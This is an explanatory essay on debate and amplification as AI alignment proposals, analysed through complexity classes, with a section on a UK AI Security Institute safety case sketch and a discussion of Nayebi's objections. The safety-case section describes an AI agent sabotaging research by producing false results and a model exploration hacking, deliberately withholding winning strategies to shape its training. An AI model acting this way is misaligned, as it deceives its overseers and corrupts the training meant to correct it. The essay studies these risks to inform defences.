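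The 2018 paper also put debate and amplification on one scale. The early posts had compared HCH with a person thinking for a long time, or with the United States economy, and neither comparison helps explain debate. Matching both proposals to PSPACE made their differences easier to see. For example, a debate can find the best holiday destination in two statements, while amplification needs a deeper tree. But the scale was rough. In 2020, Hubinger's better proof moved amplification up to EXP without any change to the proposal.

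The early posts had nothing like the paper's explanation of why debates can be short. A reader described to Christiano a tree with ten levels and ten questions per person, which contains about 1.1 billion people. A debate through the same tree would visit only ten of them, one per level.

Theorem 1 was also precise enough for other people to correct and extend. Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano's scheme had too many free variables, whereas the theorem specifies who judges, how long the debate lasts, what the debaters can compute and what counts as success. Barnes and Christiano could therefore show that cross-examination raises the class to NEXP, and Hubinger could correct his own list. By contrast, there is no agreed way to answer Christiano's question about whether copies who know no calculus could write a textbook on general relativity.

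Some of the 2018 results restated older ideas. The link between amplification and PSPACE is close to Christiano's argument about computations that fit in a gigabyte, and the 2018 paper's threshold of judging ability resembles his threshold of universality. Theorem 1 shows that an error-free polynomial-time algorithm is above the threshold for judges, but this is little help in deciding whether people are.

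The complexity version also lost the fixed limit on a judge's time. The barrier in Christiano's toy model is a string one digit too long to read in a working day. A polynomial-time judge gets more time for a longer question, so it could read the whole string. Fixed limits may matter a great deal for human judges, but they can't appear in a theory about how work grows with the size of the question.

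### Can anyone build an optimal debater?

Irving and colleagues write that the PSPACE result corresponds to "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". For the reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* who objected in July 2020 that nobody can build optimal debaters, such strength was a reason to doubt the safety arguments. The full argument runs:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P.
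2. At equilibrium, debate, HCH, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve such problems.
3. So nobody can build a machine that follows these equilibrium policies.
4. Existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about their equilibrium policies.
5. So these arguments don't establish that the systems people actually train would be safe.

The argument for debate assumes that P and PSPACE differ. The other proposals don't need this assumption, because they can reach EXP, which is known to be larger than P.

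The opening premise is false if taken literally. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary laptop can run algorithms for problems outside P, although they take far too long to be practical on large inputs. The first reader replied that "can" meant "can in practice", and the premise has good support on that reading. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson surveyed proposals for solving the hardest NP problems with soap bubbles, protein folding, quantum computers and time travel, and didn't believe any of them would work efficiently. The hardest problems in PSPACE are at least as difficult as the hardest in NP.

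But a machine that can't play perfectly on problems of every size may still play perfectly on the sizes people care about. In the debate about primes, a real computer could play Alice's part without a mistake for numbers of up to 40 bits, but not up to 400 bits. The argument therefore shows that optimal play must fail on some questions, but not that it fails on any particular one.

Rohin Shah objected that the argument confused the analogy with the real world. In the analogy, P stands for what the human can do, so the opening premise means that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which Shah thought much less plausible. The first reader answered that Hubinger's post seemed to mean P literally and didn't contain the word "analogy". Shah replied that if people could solve everything in P, and machines could solve only those problems, then no machine could ever do something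 that people can't. He concluded that one of these assumptions must be false, and rejected the one about people.

The first reader also thought AI could give people at most a polynomial speedup, which could still be enormous. If a person needs n³ steps for a task and a machine needs n, the machine needs a millionth as many steps when n is 1,000.

Another comment describes an advantage that complexity classes don't capture. In its example, nobody has a good algorithm for estimating how efficient a wind turbine design is, and a general AI system invents one. The problem was always in P, but people hadn't found the program. Much of what people hope to get from AI may be like this. A task that anyone can do and a task that needs a brilliant new algorithm can both be in P, the lowest class on the scale from P to R.

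Hubinger said it was reasonable to read his proofs as "something like analogies" that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. The first reader asked whether it was a bad sign if a proposal could reach a very large complexity class, since its optimum would then be further from anything people could build. Hubinger didn't think so, but he agreed that safety arguments need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

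Shah thought results about the optimum were still worth having. He trusted reinforcement learning algorithms more if they came with a proof that they would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, even though no real training run has either. The comparison is helpful but makes Theorem 1 look stronger than it is. A convergence proof shows that training would reach the optimum under those conditions, while Theorem 1 only describes the optimum. The theorem doesn't show that nearly optimal debaters give nearly correct answers, and sometimes they don't. Suppose Alice always puts her error in just one half of the range, and each round Bob has a 1% chance of challenging the other half. He catches her in 67% of debates that last 40 rounds, but in only about one in 23,000 that last 1,000 rounds.

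Some practical evidence also suggests that a method can work well without reaching its optimum. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a debater whose judge is the rules of Go. It became stronger than any human player, although nobody knows perfect play on a full-sized board. However, the rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game without error, so AlphaZero's success is evidence about self-play training and not about human judges.

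Irving has since defended the analogies as a guide to design. People are unreliable judges, and he expects a proposal with a higher complexity class to give them more help in noticing an AI system's mistakes, all else being equal. He also says the model leaves things out, for example the risky lie that a losing debater may gamble on. The judge in the model is a deterministic algorithm that always gives the same verdict on the same debate, so lying is never a gamble, and the model can't show which kinds of debate discourage such lies.

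### Narrowing a dispute or running a machine

Shah found some of the proofs more convincing than others. He took each one as a demonstration of how a proposal is supposed to outperform a person. In the proof for debate, two players narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it, and people expect real debates to reward honesty for the same reason. In Hubinger's proofs, H follows a Turing machine step by step, and Shah didn't expect any of the proposals to work that way in practice.

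The distinction is good, but it doesn't divide the proofs as neatly as Shah suggests. The proof of Theorem 1 also uses a Turing machine, to show that debate covers every problem in PSPACE. For a particular problem, such as counting primes or deciding who wins a game of Go, the debaters can narrow down their disagreement without one.

Amplification can also handle particular problems without a Turing machine. In the wildcard task, for example, the copies split the sum naturally. Hubinger used Turing machines throughout partly because he wasn't confident about the standard examples of the hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP.

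Even the EXP result has a more natural version, close to Christiano's old chess example. Suppose H wants to know whether White can force a win within t moves on an n-by-n board. H tries each legal move and asks a copy whether White can still force a win from the new position within t − 1 moves. The limit t may be exponentially large, but H can write it down in polynomially many digits, and because t shrinks each time, the questions can't loop. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that every problem in EXP translates into a question about chess on a large enough board. The copies only have to think about chess, although the translation itself relies on simulating a machine.

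Shah's criticism applies most strongly to market making. In Hubinger's proof, H ignores any argument that doesn't have one of a few fixed forms, such as "the answer is yes because M predicts yes from this state of the tape". No human judge would behave like this, and the proof shows little about which arguments would win if the judge listened to all of them. Irving, too, suspects that R isn't the right class for market making once the theory accounts for practical obstacles, though he has no formal version of this view.

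A proof that resembles the real procedure can also help researchers find the procedure's weak points. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, for example, are a problem for the step in the proof of Theorem 1 where Bob has to say which half of Alice's claim is false.

### Classifying the question of whether alignment is possible

Some people use the classes for questions that aren't about training at all. In an online discussion of whether aligned AI is possible, one commenter treated an AI design as x and a flaw in it as y, then compared the resulting questions with similar ones about ciphers:

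| Form | About ciphers | About AI designs | What cryptographers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃y (NP) | Does this cipher have a flaw? | Does this design have a flaw? | One researcher finds it |
| ∀y (coNP) | Is this cipher secure? | Is this design aligned? | Many people try to break it and fail |
| ∃x ∀y (Σ2) | Is there a fast, secure cipher? | Is there an aligned design? | The whole field enters a contest |
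| ∀x ∃y (Π2) | Is every cipher this fast insecure? | Is every design flawed? | They leave the question open |

Π2 is like Σ2 but starts with "for all" instead of "there exists". The commenter used it to criticise a plan to look for a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible. Looking for an argument that people can check is only an NP problem, because the argument is the witness. But every design could be flawed without any short argument that proves it, so a failed search would be poor evidence that alignment is possible.

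A co-author of the debate paper replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument that explains why. He added that NP problems aren't obviously easier in practice than Σ2 problems. Both classes contain problems that nobody can solve, so in either case people have to rely on special structure.

The classification makes no sense if taken literally, because complexity classes apply to infinite families of questions and "Is aligned AI possible?" is a single question. The pattern of "there exists" and "for all" still applies, and it helps to show what kind of evidence could settle each question.

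### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute gives the 2018 theorem a minor role in its most detailed plan for using debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The sketch describes itself as the first to use theory about training, not the results of tests, as its central evidence. A developer would have to defend four claims:

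1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Theorem 1 establishes none of these. The sketch mentions it only as background, along with the NEXP result for cross-examination, and adds that it is unclear whether debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power. The claim about mistakes concerns approximate equilibria that realistic debaters can reach, so it relies on prover-estimator debate instead. In effect, the institute has accepted the 2020 objection and set out what a safety argument would need besides a result about perfect play.

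The claim that training has reached an equilibrium may be the hardest to defend. A model could deliberately avoid some winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The sketch suggests two early ideas for checking this. The first is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The second is to use a trusted model's best answer out of many attempts to estimate how much a debater should be able to discover.

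The claim about outcomes depends on where developers use the system. In the sketch, one copy discusses research with developers but can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset along with the datacentre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, partly because people are more likely to share a bias about them.

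The aim is to make each mistake cheap and to correct the system before mistakes add up. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the next round of training, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one is

O(ρk√T)

If we ignore the constant and set k to 10, the shortfall after 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000ρ, or 10% of the worst possible total. After a million decisions, it is at most 1%. This bound isn't reassuring if a single decision could be catastrophic, because ρ would then be too large. Debate also doesn't provide a perfect training signal, since the human judgments it depends on may be wrong.

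The sketch concedes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way. It suggests combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases mostly justify systems that developers have already built. In established safety-critical industries, where AI researchers borrowed the term, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how it could cause harm and how to prevent this. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch. The plan begins with choosing a setting where mistakes do little harm, and training continues after deployment. But the sketch concentrates on one hazard, research sabotage, and most of the argument is about whether a particular training method would prevent it.

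### Nayebi's objections

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi argues that the assumptions behind debate are too restrictive. He says that interactive-proof methods apply only to mathematically precise problems, and that debate needs a correct and unbiased human. He adds that the theorem IP = PSPACE fails when human judgment is an oracle, and that doubly-efficient debate excludes problems without a polynomially long transcript that people can verify.

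The point about IP = PSPACE is true but doesn't affect Theorem 1, because its proof uses quantified formulas and works with any oracle. Nayebi also presents doubly-efficient debate as a way around the oracle problem, but two-player debate never had that problem.

His other objections are stronger. Theorem 1 does need a judge who makes no mistakes, and later protocols tolerate mistakes only under further assumptions. The objection about transcripts identifies a gap that prover-estimator debate was proposed to fill four months later. The demand for mathematical precision is partly right. A debate can end with a question that calls for human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, but the steps that lead to that question still have to fit together exactly.

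Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the point about IP = PSPACE but keeps the objection that debate relies critically on exact verification by a correct and unbiased judge. That objection is hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper that lists debate as robust to noisy messages or judgments.

Nayebi's alternative is to treat alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates on M objectives differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two agents and one objective, he proves that they can do this in

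O(D + 1/(ε²δ²))

messages, where D is the number of possible situations. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is about a trillion. The debate about primes of up to 40 bits also covers about a trillion cases, but it takes only 40 rounds.

Nayebi counts the messages needed to reconcile the agents' beliefs, whereas a debate only has to settle one question. Nayebi classes debate as a special case in which two agents must agree exactly, but in a zero-sum debate the judge picks a winner even if the debaters still disagree. Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since two agents can share a false belief. Nayebi proves that communication must grow in proportion to D only for a restricted family of protocols. His general lower bound, which is proportional to MN² log(1/ε), doesn't contain D. That bound still means that doubling the number of agents, N, quadruples the minimum communication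 needed in the worst case. Nayebi concludes that developers should aim for agreement on a short list of values instead of trying to encode all of them.

He also argues that when there are many possible situations and a limited number of training samples, training will miss some of the rare situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Oversight should therefore concentrate on the dangerous cases. Debate does something like this within a single question, because Bob looks for the worst error and points the judge to it. But debate doesn't help with a dangerous question that never comes up in training, which is one reason the institute's sketch limits the system to work where a few wrong answers do little harm.
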